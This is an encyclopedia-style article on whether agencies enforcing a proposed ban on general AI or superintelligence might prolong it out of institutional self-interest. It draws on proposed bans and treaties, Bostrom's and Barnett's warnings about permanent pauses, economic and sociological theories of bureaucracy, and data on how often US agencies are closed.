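# Institutional self-interest of agencies enforcing AI prohibitions

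## What a ban on general AI would need, and the worry about its enforcers

Institutional self-interest, a concept from the study of bureaucracy, is an agency's stake in its own budget, staff, powers and mission, as distinct from the purpose it exists to serve. Some researchers and legislators want governments to ban anyone from building general AI (AI that can do most of the mental work people do), or at least the superintelligence that might follow it. The agencies needed to enforce such a ban might come to defend it to ensure their own survival, even after the reasons for it had weakened.

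No ban on general AI is in force. In September 2026, US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass. A British bill with the same aim lacks the government's support, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The most detailed international plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted it, concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for it does not yet exist. With no ban in force, evidence about how its enforcers would behave has to come from agencies that did comparable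 work in other fields.

### What the ban would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (the system acts without supervision), generality (it can do almost any task) and intelligence (it does those tasks well). A system that has all three at the level of the best humans could replace people outright. An AI system counts as tool AI if at least one of the three is missing or limited. A chess program, for example, plays extremely well but does nothing else, and a chatbot may do many tasks well but acts only when a person directs it. Aguirre would allow tool AI to become very powerful, in medicine and science for example, as long as people can still control it.

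People disagree about where tool AI ends. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a much lower threshold, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises the natural objection that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Because the wording is so open to interpretation, the agency applying the definition would in practice decide much of what the ban means.

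Capabilities are also hard to predict before a system exists, so Aguirre's proposal and the MIRI draft treaty both regulate the amount of computation used to train a model. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is over the upper limit. The treaty aims to let people keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a new model with that much computation.

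### Why a statute would not be enough

From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions with a permitted model. Someone has to license training runs in the middle band, know where the chips are, and inspect on site what they are doing. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones along the supply chain. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (high-end Nvidia chips, about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the hardware because remote checking methods are immature.

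States would also want proof that other states were complying. The drafters expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure neither. They also want limits on research, since better algorithms can substitute for more chips. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and they would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

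The job does not get smaller once inspectors have counted the chips. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need approval. Restrictions on research are supposed to slow this decline, but someone still has to monitor it and lower the thresholds when necessary.

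An enforcement body is any national or international agency that licenses, inspects, verifies or punishes under a ban. A ban that followed MIRI's design would need several such bodies for as long as it lasted, which might be decades. They would need permanent staff, rare technical skills, access to secrets and some discretion over the rules.

### The worry as an argument

Set out in steps, the worry about these bodies runs as follows.

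1. The designers of the ban intend it to be temporary.
2. Ending it takes a judgement that the danger has passed.
3. The enforcement bodies hold much of the evidence for that judgement.
4. They lose budget, staff, powers and mission if their government accepts it.
5. Organisations are slow to find, or to report, facts that would put them out of business.
6. So the judgement may come later than the evidence warrants, or never.

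Most of the proposals support premise 1. Aguirre leaves open a later, deliberate choice to build more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. The Sanders–Casar bill is the exception, since it would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI short of superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), that pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so the department would partly control the end date.

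Premise 2 holds for the MIRI treaty too. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, none of which can be checked by looking up a number. There should be a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and an established consensus on which methods work. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring.

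Premise 3 is only partly right. Enforcement bodies would know better than anyone how many chips had gone missing, how many covert projects inspectors had caught, and how well the controls worked. But whether alignment methods work is a scientific question, and the scientists who could answer it need not work for the enforcers. Still, under a ban those scientists would need a licence to run large experiments, so an enforcement body could refuse licences and prevent anyone from producing the evidence for its own closure, without having to falsify anything.

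Premise 4 also has a complication. If restrictions end with the launch of one monitored global project, somebody has to monitor it, and the people who spent years inspecting data centres are the obvious candidates. The end of the ban might then change their duties rather than end their jobs, though much depends on whether the founding documents promise them the new role.

The sponsor, meaning the legislature or group of states that funds an agency and can close it, would formally make the decision to end the ban. It can overrule the agency, but may hesitate on a technical question where the agency is its main source of information. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which is a claim about how agencies behave, and only the record of real agencies can show how often it is true.

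### Two warnings about pauses that do not end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why ending a ban late would matter. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. A launch that kills everyone with probability x would still lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 per cent. When he allows for waiting while safety research advances, the best choice under many of the model's settings is to pause for months or a few years once general AI becomes possible. Under few settings is it best to pause for decades.

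If these assumptions hold, a ban that outlasts its purpose leads to an enormous number of deaths. But the assumptions are open to challenge. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now living, and he notes that very long delays can be worth it for future generations if they lower the risk of extinction. Even in his own model, if the initial risk is extreme and safety work makes almost no progress, the best policy is never to launch.

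Bostrom then lists ways a pause could go wrong, one of which is that a short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He describes two ways this might happen. The first is procrastination, in which decision-makers reach the launch date, think "not today", and reason the same way at the next date. The second can happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new cohort has good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and by then another cohort has taken over. Neither mechanism depends on the jobs or budgets of enforcement staff, as the argument above does. Bostrom does name "bureaucratization" among the risks of government action, but he doesn't explain how it would prolong a pause. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in most settings, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international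 body with wide discretion over timing.

He raises the same concern when he compares three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no agency and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to outstay its usefulness, especially if it grows out of a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international prohibition with strict verification avoids some dangers of a national one, such as a shift of AI work into the military, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The features that make a ban effective therefore also remove the outside pressure to end it. If enforcement staff did have a stake in delay, they would meet the least resistance under this kind of ban.

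Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is not on the MIRI team that includes Peter Barnett, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. A government might write such a ban into law from the start, or it might keep extending a temporary one. As an example of extension, he cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was planned for three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators might also tighten the rules until they amounted to a ban, as he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

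Barnett expects a pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove a new AI system safe. Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the larger the sudden jump in capability when it ends, and the more frightening it becomes to end it. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, may also support the ban. Barnett's only example about agencies is American nuclear regulators, who he says can add restrictions without any obvious limit, but he does not claim that they do so to protect their budgets.

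### What advocates of a ban reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued for a worldwide ban, agree that the ban must end. "A monitoring regime shouldn't last forever," they write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement. They doubt that it could, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or some rogue actor would evade the controls. They propose using the time under a ban to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers exist who could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. They guess that holding humanity where it is now permanently would take draconian control over what people think and do, and they would consider it a poor choice even without such control.

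This answers the charge that advocates secretly want a permanent ban. It does less to answer the worry about enforcers, since the intentions of a ban's founders do not bind the officials who run it thirty years later. It also changes what "never" would mean in the argument's conclusion. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that controls eventually leak, general AI will arrive even if enforcers cling to a ban, and their clinging will make it more likely to come from a covert project, without the precautions that an orderly lifting of the ban would allow.

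Advocates also reply that an enforcer may defend the ban because the ban is right, and this argument is harder to rebut. Scher and colleagues think that alignment may take decades to solve, that a five-year pause might not be enough, and that mass unemployment and the concentration of power would need attention even if alignment proved easy. If they are correct, and the chief inspector testifies in the fifteenth year of a ban that it is too early to stop, the testimony alone would not show whether the inspector was being honest or was worried about the agency's budget.

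Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the danger persists and that it has passed. If the agency reports "danger" nine times in ten when the danger is real and one time in ten when it is not, such a report should raise the legislator's estimate from 50 to 90 per cent. If self-interest would lead the agency to report "danger" in either case, the estimate should stay at 50, even though the report may well be true. The legislator would then need evidence from people whose jobs don't depend on the answer, or from an agency with a record of giving up powers when the facts changed.

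## Why agencies defend their budgets, staff and mission

Economists and sociologists have tried to explain why organisations resist conclusions that would lead to their closure. Economists argue that officials benefit when their agency has a larger budget, while sociologists place more emphasis on belief, habit and reputation. The economic theory is precise enough to test, and the results have been mixed at best.

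### Niskanen's model of a budget-seeking agency

The American economist William Niskanen published the best-known version of the economic theory in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He treats an agency as a firm with a single customer, its sponsor, which can buy the service only from that agency. The sponsor gives the agency a yearly budget in return for a promised amount of work, rather than paying by the unit.

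Officials cannot keep a profit, so Niskanen assumed that they maximise their agency's budget instead. In an earlier paper, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what an official might want: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and an agency that is easy to run and easy to change. He argued that all of these grow with the total budget. He thought the assumption would work even for officials who care little about money and mainly want to make changes in the public interest.

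Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, set out the mathematics of the 1971 model. Let Q be the agency's output, for example the number of inspections it carries out in a year. The most the sponsor would pay for Q inspections is

B = aQ − bQ²

Here a is roughly the value of the first inspection, and b sets how fast the value of further inspections falls. The cost of the work is

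C = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first inspection and d sets how fast costs rise. The agency knows this cost and the sponsor does not. The sponsor reveals what it would pay for each level of output, and the head of the agency picks the level with the largest budget, provided that B is at least as large as C.

Suppose a = 100, b = 1, c = 60 and d = 0, with money in thousands of dollars, so each inspection costs $60,000. The budget would peak at $2.5 million for Q = a/2b = 50 inspections. But 50 inspections would cost $3 million, so the agency's head has to settle for the highest output the budget covers. That is 40 inspections, where 100Q − Q² = 60Q and the budget and total cost are both $2.4 million. The general formula for this output is Q = (a − c)/(b + d).

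The sponsor would have preferred half as many inspections, because its net benefit, B − C = 40Q − Q², peaks at 20. Those 20 are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, so the sponsor gains 400. At 40 inspections it gains nothing, because losses on the late inspections cancel the surplus from the early ones. The fortieth is worth only about 20 and costs 60. An auditor looking for waste would not find any, because the agency does too many inspections but does each one at the lowest possible cost.

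If an inspection costs 30 instead of 60, the agency can reach the peak of the budget curve, where the sponsor would pay 2,500 for 50 inspections that cost 1,500. Officials have no reason to offer a fifty-first, which would lower the budget, and they can spend the remaining 1,000 on unnecessary staff or comfortable offices. The sponsor's ideal is now 35 inspections. Economists call this agency demand-constrained because the sponsor's demand limits its output, whereas they call the agency in the earlier example cost-constrained.

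Taken literally, the model predicts an agency that is too large but not permanent. The agency does at most twice the work worth doing, and its budget falls to zero if the sponsor comes to value even the first inspection at less than its cost. To keep the agency going after the danger has passed, officials would have to keep the sponsor's estimate of a high. Niskanen expected them to try, and to spend a significant part of their time on promotion. In the example where inspections cost 60 each, persuading the sponsor that a is 110 instead of 100, a 10 per cent increase, raises output from 40 to 50 inspections and the budget by 25 per cent, from 2,400 to 3,000.

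He also noticed that because the public gets no net benefit from such an agency, the main support for keeping it open comes from its own staff and from the people who sell it specialised labour and equipment. Under a ban on general AI, these suppliers might include the makers of chip-monitoring devices.

### Sponsors who bargain and officials who want other things

In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that officials care about slack, the part of the budget left after covering the minimum cost of the agency's work. Officials who cared only about slack would carry out the right number of inspections, 35 at a cost of 30 each, but would charge the sponsor everything those inspections were worth to it. Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, accepted the criticism and revised his model so that officials value both output and slack. If they give the two equal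 weight, the agency does a third more work than it should. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, predicted that modern US federal agencies would favour slack, because rising incomes make it more attractive than a larger budget. Officials who seek slack have less reason to push for unnecessary inspections, but they would still lose the benefits of slack if the agency closed.

Niskanen's sponsor is also strangely passive, since it announces the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the agency choose the level. Miller and Moe gave the sponsor, in practice a legislative committee, a more active role. Their committee offers a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. Officials can still exploit the committee if they know its demand in advance. For example, if they know it would buy 25 inspections at 50 each, they can report a cost of 50 when the true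 cost is 30.

The result changes if the committee keeps its demand secret and makes the agency submit its offer first. Officials who want the largest budget at whatever price the committee later sets will promise as many inspections as that price can cover, which reveals the true cost of an inspection. The committee then buys 35 inspections at $30,000 each. The table compares the outcomes when an inspection costs $30,000, with money in thousands of dollars.

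| Assumption | Inspections | Budget | True cost | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials choose, and want the largest budget | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Officials choose, and want only slack | 35 | 2,275 | 1,050 | 0 |
| Sponsor buys by the unit and reveals its demand | 25 | 1,250 | 750 | 625 |
| Sponsor buys by the unit and hides its demand | 35 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,225 |

Miller and Moe concluded that the size of government depends more on how a legislature organises its oversight than on officials' appetite for money. Niskanen's result still holds if oversight committee members want far more of the service than a typical legislator does and if the agency can present its costs however it likes. If most legislators are indifferent to the service, the agency may even be too small.

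Their committee knows what an inspection is worth to it, but a legislature overseeing an AI ban would learn this largely from the enforcement body. Hiding its demand for inspections would not protect the legislature from a misleading account of the danger.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, questioned whether senior officials want larger budgets. Dollery and Hamburger (1995) explain his reasoning in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a budget increase, but most of the benefit goes to lower-ranking staff. Senior officials can gain more from what Dunleavy called bureau-shaping, which means turning the agency into a small, collegial unit that does interesting policy work close to ministers, and moving routine tasks elsewhere.

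Dunleavy made an exception for agencies, such as regulators, that spend most of their budget on their own salaries and running costs. He expected budget-seeking to be more common in these agencies, which include most enforcement bodies and would include an inspectorate for AI data centres. A pensions department, by contrast, passes nearly all its money on to pensioners, so its officials gain little from a larger budget.

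Dollery and Hamburger checked both theories against Australian federal agencies in 1982–83 and 1991–92. Across individual agencies, they found no correlation between the share of the budget an agency spent on itself and the growth of its staff. Staff in regulatory and taxing bodies did rise by about half, from 16,755 to 25,456, while total staff fell by 7 per cent, which seems to support Dunleavy's exception. But which agencies grew and which shrank fitted the Labor government's priorities better than it fitted either theory.

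Evidence from Britain also counts against bureau-shaping. From 1988 the government moved the delivery of many services into separate executive agencies, a change that Dunleavy's theory says senior officials would want. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, interviewed 77 retired and serving senior officials from four departments and concluded that politicians, above all Margaret Thatcher, had driven the change. More than 80 per cent of the officials said that heads of departments now spent more of their time on management, and none said that they had gained a larger role in policy. Retired officials may remember their own motives too favourably, but a reform that left them with less of the work they supposedly wanted is poor evidence that they designed it.

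### What officials gain from growth

If officials seek growth to raise their pay, pay should rise faster in agencies that grow. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, tested this on 15,000 US federal employees in 45 agencies, comparing salaries in 1980 and 1985. Only one of their many tests found a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Doubling an agency's size would have raised salaries by 4.4 per cent. Without the Defense Department in the sample, the effect disappeared. Congress sets one national pay scale for white-collar staff, and seniority counts heavily in promotion, so employees advance at much the same speed in shrinking and growing agencies. Federal unions lobby effectively, but mostly over pay and employment rules for all federal staff, and seldom for a particular agency's programmes.

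Opinion surveys also give little support to Niskanen's budget-maximising theory. In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the spending preferences of senior US officials with those of the public. According to Government Executive (2002), she found that the officials did not favour more spending on their own agency's programmes over other priorities. Career officials at the health department wanted to spend less than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research. But officials give up nothing by favouring lower spending in a survey, and the same people may argue hard for a larger budget when the annual request is due.

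*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, is the main review of this research. Overall, it found that agencies usually ask for more money, but it found weaker evidence that officials gain much from larger budgets or get their way against politicians.

Nearly all of this evidence is about agencies' growth rather than their survival, which is the worry with an AI ban. An official whose salary does not depend on the agency's size may still care a great deal whether it exists. If it closed, civil service rules might provide the official with another post, but someone who had spent fifteen years learning to verify the use of AI chips would lose most of the value of that expertise. Staff of an international inspectorate might have no guaranteed post to go to. The studies of pay therefore weaken Niskanen's account of why agencies expand, but they provide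 little evidence of how staff would react to a proposal to close their agency.

### Belief, autonomy and reputation

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs put more weight on officials' convictions. He described "zealots", who devote themselves to a narrow policy and push for it whatever the obstacles. Zealots often get new agencies started, because few other people would put in the effort. The agency then tends to recruit people who share its aims, partly because managers prefer them and partly because sceptics don't apply.

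An AI enforcement body would probably recruit in the same way. It would need people who understand how to train advanced models and are willing to spend their careers stopping others from training them. Most of those people would already believe that general AI is dangerous. They might be right, but few people at the agency would be inclined to notice if they weren't.

A change of policy could make the staff even more uniform. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a mathematical model of officials who dislike the policies a president imposes on them. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while some officials with more extreme views stay, hoping to shape policy under a later president. If the same happened after a government began to relax an AI ban, the ban's most committed defenders would be among those who stayed.

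The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought agency heads often care more about autonomy than money. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he pointed out that they sometimes turn down new tasks that would bring larger budgets, because the tasks would also bring rivals, critics or a confused sense of purpose. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long resisted taking on drug enforcement. On this view, the head of an AI inspectorate might accept a smaller budget but fight hard against an outside panel that could decide what counts as general AI.

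Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration, adds reputation to these motives. It argues that the agency's authority rests on what doctors, companies, legislators and the public believe about its competence and vigilance, and that its officials act to protect those beliefs. Concern for reputation can make an agency reluctant to lift a restriction, since people blame officials more for lifting one that proves necessary than for keeping an unnecessary one. But it can also give the agency a reason to lift one. If independent scientists came to agree that a type of AI system was safe, an inspectorate that kept warning about it would make its other warnings less credible.

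### When the means become the end

Officials may also defend a rule out of habit. The sociologist Robert Merton described this process, which he called the displacement of goals, in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An organisation needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it. Over time the staff come to value a rule for its own sake and apply it even when doing so defeats its purpose.

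Philip Selznick found a related problem in the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in the American South. The agency needed local support to survive, so it gave established farming organisations a say in its programmes. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick showed that the agency then changed its programmes to keep these allies' support. For instance, the allies helped overturn its policy of keeping a strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

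Under an AI ban, the limit on computation is the obvious example of a rule that could become an end in itself, though it is only a proxy for danger. If researchers later found that the amount of computation was a poor guide to what a model could do, inspectors who had spent their careers counting operations might keep enforcing the limit, sincerely believing that they should.

International bodies have an extra source of power. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that states defer to these bodies because they seem expert and impartial, which lets their staff define the problems they work on. The staff decide who counts as a refugee or which economic policies are sound, and governments act on those categories. Staff who are far from the people affected can also get little feedback when a policy goes wrong. The technical staff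 of an AI treaty would have similar power if they decided which systems counted as dangerous.

When an organisation achieves or loses its goal and adopts another, sociologists call it goal succession. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that raised money to fight polio. After a vaccine proved effective in 1955, the charity turned to birth defects and kept its network of volunteers. Goal succession is often useful because it preserves skills and contacts that took years to build. It could also weaken the motive to prolong an AI ban, because staff who expect another mission have less to fear when the present one ends. But the new mission may be one that nobody would have created an agency to pursue.

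### Three channels of influence

An enforcement body cannot extend a ban by itself, but its staff can influence the sponsor's decision through what they report, which cases they pursue and which powers they request.

An agency's reports directly affect its sponsor's estimate of the danger, which is the a in Niskanen's model. Officials can usually raise that estimate without lying, for example by describing every near miss in detail, leaving out how many facilities passed inspection, or commissioning studies of new risks but none of whether old risks have faded. The sociologist Donald Dickson argued in 1968 that the US Federal Bureau of Narcotics promoted alarm about marijuana in the 1930s to protect its own position.

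The cases an agency chooses determine what it can report. If 10 of 1,000 data centres break the rules and inspectors visit the 20 that look most suspicious, they might catch 8 offenders. They could then truthfully say that 40 per cent of inspections found a violation, although only 1 per cent of data centres are in breach. Visiting suspicious sites first is also good inspection practice. If serious violations became rare, the inspectors could keep up their caseload by pursuing borderline examples of tool AI.

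Requests for new powers are the most visible of the three, because the sponsor has to approve them. These requests, too, often have a good innocent explanation. For example, a competent inspectorate will ask for lower limits on computation as algorithms improve. Each reduction will also bring more laboratories under its supervision and give it more work. Established companies with licences may support the request because lower limits keep out competitors, which is one way that regulatory capture and an agency's own interests can lead to the same policy.

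### Telling interest from judgement

Officials who sincerely fear the danger and officials who want to protect their agency will often both issue warnings, ask for staff and object to budget cuts. The same official can have both motives. Someone who investigates covert AI projects every day will find the threat vivid and will believe warnings that also protect the agency. Recruitment makes this more likely, since the agency can hire people who already believe those warnings and never ask anyone to say something they don't believe.

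A rule may also survive because changing it is too much trouble. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against AI-specific laws partly on the ground that rulemaking in the United States has become so burdensome and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it, leaving outdated rules in force. An old computation limit that nobody has revised is therefore weak evidence that officials are protecting themselves.

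To tell the two motives apart, a sponsor has to look for conduct that is more likely under one than the other. If an inspectorate's gravest warnings tend to follow proposals to cut its budget, and seldom follow the discovery of a covert project, self-interest is the better explanation. But a cut can itself create danger by leaving sites without inspectors, so warnings about something the cut would not affect, such as whether alignment methods work, are better evidence of motive.

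The sponsor can also compare the standards of evidence that officials apply to welcome and unwelcome findings. An agency that accepts a single anecdote as proof of danger, but demands years of replicated experiments as proof of safety, may be protecting itself. The unequal standard may also be justified, if wrongly declaring a system safe could kill everyone and wrongly declaring it dangerous would only cause delay. A better test is how officials treat evidence of danger that is bad for the agency, such as a study showing that its inspections miss most violations or that the main threat now falls under another agency's authority. Officials who are only being cautious should take such a study as seriously as any other warning, so dismissing it shows a preference for warnings that justify their own work.

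Offering officials a trade could show whether they mainly want money or believe in the mission. An official who mainly wanted a secure budget should accept looser restrictions in return for a permanent inspectorate. One of Downs's zealots, who believes in the mission, would refuse and might even give up staff to keep the restrictions tight. A promise of future employment would therefore reduce resistance only from officials who mainly want a secure budget.

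The clearest evidence of an agency's self-interest comes once its task is done. Officials may recommend closure, hand their powers to another body, or identify a new threat that needs the same staff and budget. A sponsor must decide whether to trust them before then, but it can watch how they handle individual requirements that may no longer be needed. For example, if a ten-year record shows that a reporting requirement has never helped detect a violation, the inspectorate can propose dropping it or ask for ten more years of data.

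## How often agencies and international bodies are closed

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tested the common saying that government agencies never die. If the saying is true, an AI enforcement body would probably outlast its purpose whatever its staff wanted. Kaufman, a political scientist, traced 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. David Lewis later found that most agencies created after the Second World War had closed within about fifty years.

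### Counts that seem to disagree

The hazard rate is the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year will close during that year. If the rate h is constant, the share of agencies that survive fifty years is (1 − h)^50. Of Kaufman's 175 agencies, 148 survived, a share of 0.846, so h is about 0.0033. Roughly one agency in 300 closed each year, and at that rate about half would last two centuries.

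*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the US government's official directory to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent) had closed. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the hazard rate was 251/6,550, or 3.8 per cent a year. That is more than eleven times Kaufman's rate, and at that rate half of all new agencies would close within 18 years.

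Two other counts fall in between. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers the New Deal agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's government created in his first term. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) covers independent agencies, which are outside the cabinet departments.

| Count | Agencies | Closed | Hazard rate per year |
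|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 listed between 1933 and 2011 | 74 (52%) | 1.5% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal agencies | 63 created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |

Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's estimates comes from which agencies they studied. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed any agency that began and ended between them, such as the Public Works Administration (1933 to 1943). He also looked only at executive departments, and many of his agencies did work that any government needs. His rate is a reasonable estimate for established agencies of that kind but is of little use for new ones. Lewis's sample has the opposite bias, since none of his agencies could be older than 51.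 An AI enforcement body would at first be more like Lewis's agencies, and might come to resemble Kaufman's if it lasted a few decades.

They also disagreed about when an agency has ended. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of staff disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. In 1949, for example, Congress moved the National Archives into a larger agency under a slightly different name. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues treat it as the same one because the director and staff stayed in the same building. The reference article *Organizational Demography* describes a broader view, held by some scholars, that a change of name alone can end an agency's previous form, as when the Dutch air traffic service was renamed in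 1998.

### Closed agencies whose rules survive

Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up a power, and that when an agency closes, another usually takes over its functions. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it gave the remaining work to a new board. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, mention that the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four separate law enforcement agencies. The drug laws remained, and one larger agency enforced them.

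Closures that look the same in the statistics can affect staff very differently. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service. More than 1,200 Bureau of Mines employees lost their jobs within three months, and most of the bureau's functions ended. Most of the biologists at the National Biological Service moved with their work to the US Geological Survey. Officials who expect to move with their work have much less reason to resist a closure.

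It is hard to say how common each kind of ending is. Of the 74 independent agencies that closed, Boin and colleagues classed only eight as merged, absorbed or replaced, which suggests that clean endings are more common than Lewis implies. But they tracked organisations rather than tasks, and an existing department can take over a closed agency's task without absorbing the agency.

A high closure rate among agencies is therefore only limited reassurance about an AI ban. A legislature could abolish the inspectorate and leave the limit on computation in force under another department, and it would have to repeal the limit itself to end the ban.

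### What gets an agency closed

Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed at any given time was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when control was split between the parties. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

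These results suggest that agencies often close because their opponents have won power, whether or not their work is done. If one party created an AI enforcement body against the other's wishes, it might close while the danger was still real. Critics of a ban worry about the opposite failure, in which the body outlasts the danger. A statute with support from both parties would guard against early closure, but it would also make the body harder to close later.

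Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses closed 83 per cent of the New Deal agencies that ended, so the party that had created the agencies was responsible for most of these closures. Eight of the 63 New Deal agencies were relief organisations, set up to deal with the poverty and unemployment of the Depression. They lasted eight years on average, while the other 55 had averaged 31 years by 2007. Boin and colleagues think the relief organisations lost their reason to exist once mass unemployment subsided.

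This is the best evidence in these data that a sponsor will close an agency when the need for it passes. However, anyone could see that unemployment had fallen, whereas a legislature would have no comparable statistic to show that general AI had become safe to build.

A sunset clause sets an end date for an agency or limits it to a fixed budget or task, and the evidence is mixed on whether such clauses shorten agencies' lives. Eleven New Deal agencies began with one, but it had no statistically significant effect on how long they lasted. Among the 142 independent agencies, those with a sunset clause had about two and a half times the hazard rate of the others. Both samples contain few agencies with sunset clauses, and in both some agencies outlived theirs.

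Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, so a shortage of money does not reliably lead to closures either. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay off or relocate staff and find someone else to run the programmes it keeps.

### Whether agencies become safer with age

Downs, the economist who described bureaucratic zealots, thought that agencies become less likely to be closed as they age, because they have had longer to win allies. Carpenter and Lewis proposed a mathematical model in which the risk of closure first rises and then falls. In the model, a politician cannot observe directly how well an agency works and learns about it only from occasional scandals and failures. Closing the agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so the politician waits until the failures pass a threshold.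 A new agency is safe because it has no record yet. The risk rises as failures expose the worst agencies, and falls once those agencies are gone.

To test the model, they removed the temporary agencies from Lewis's data and made some corrections, leaving 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed. The hazard rate peaked about five years after an agency's creation in the raw data, and between five and twelve years in the fitted curves. With other factors held constant, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about double those in the first. That difference is only just significant at the 10 per cent level, so the early rise is not certain, but a separate test on the shape of the whole curve rejected Downs's steady decline.

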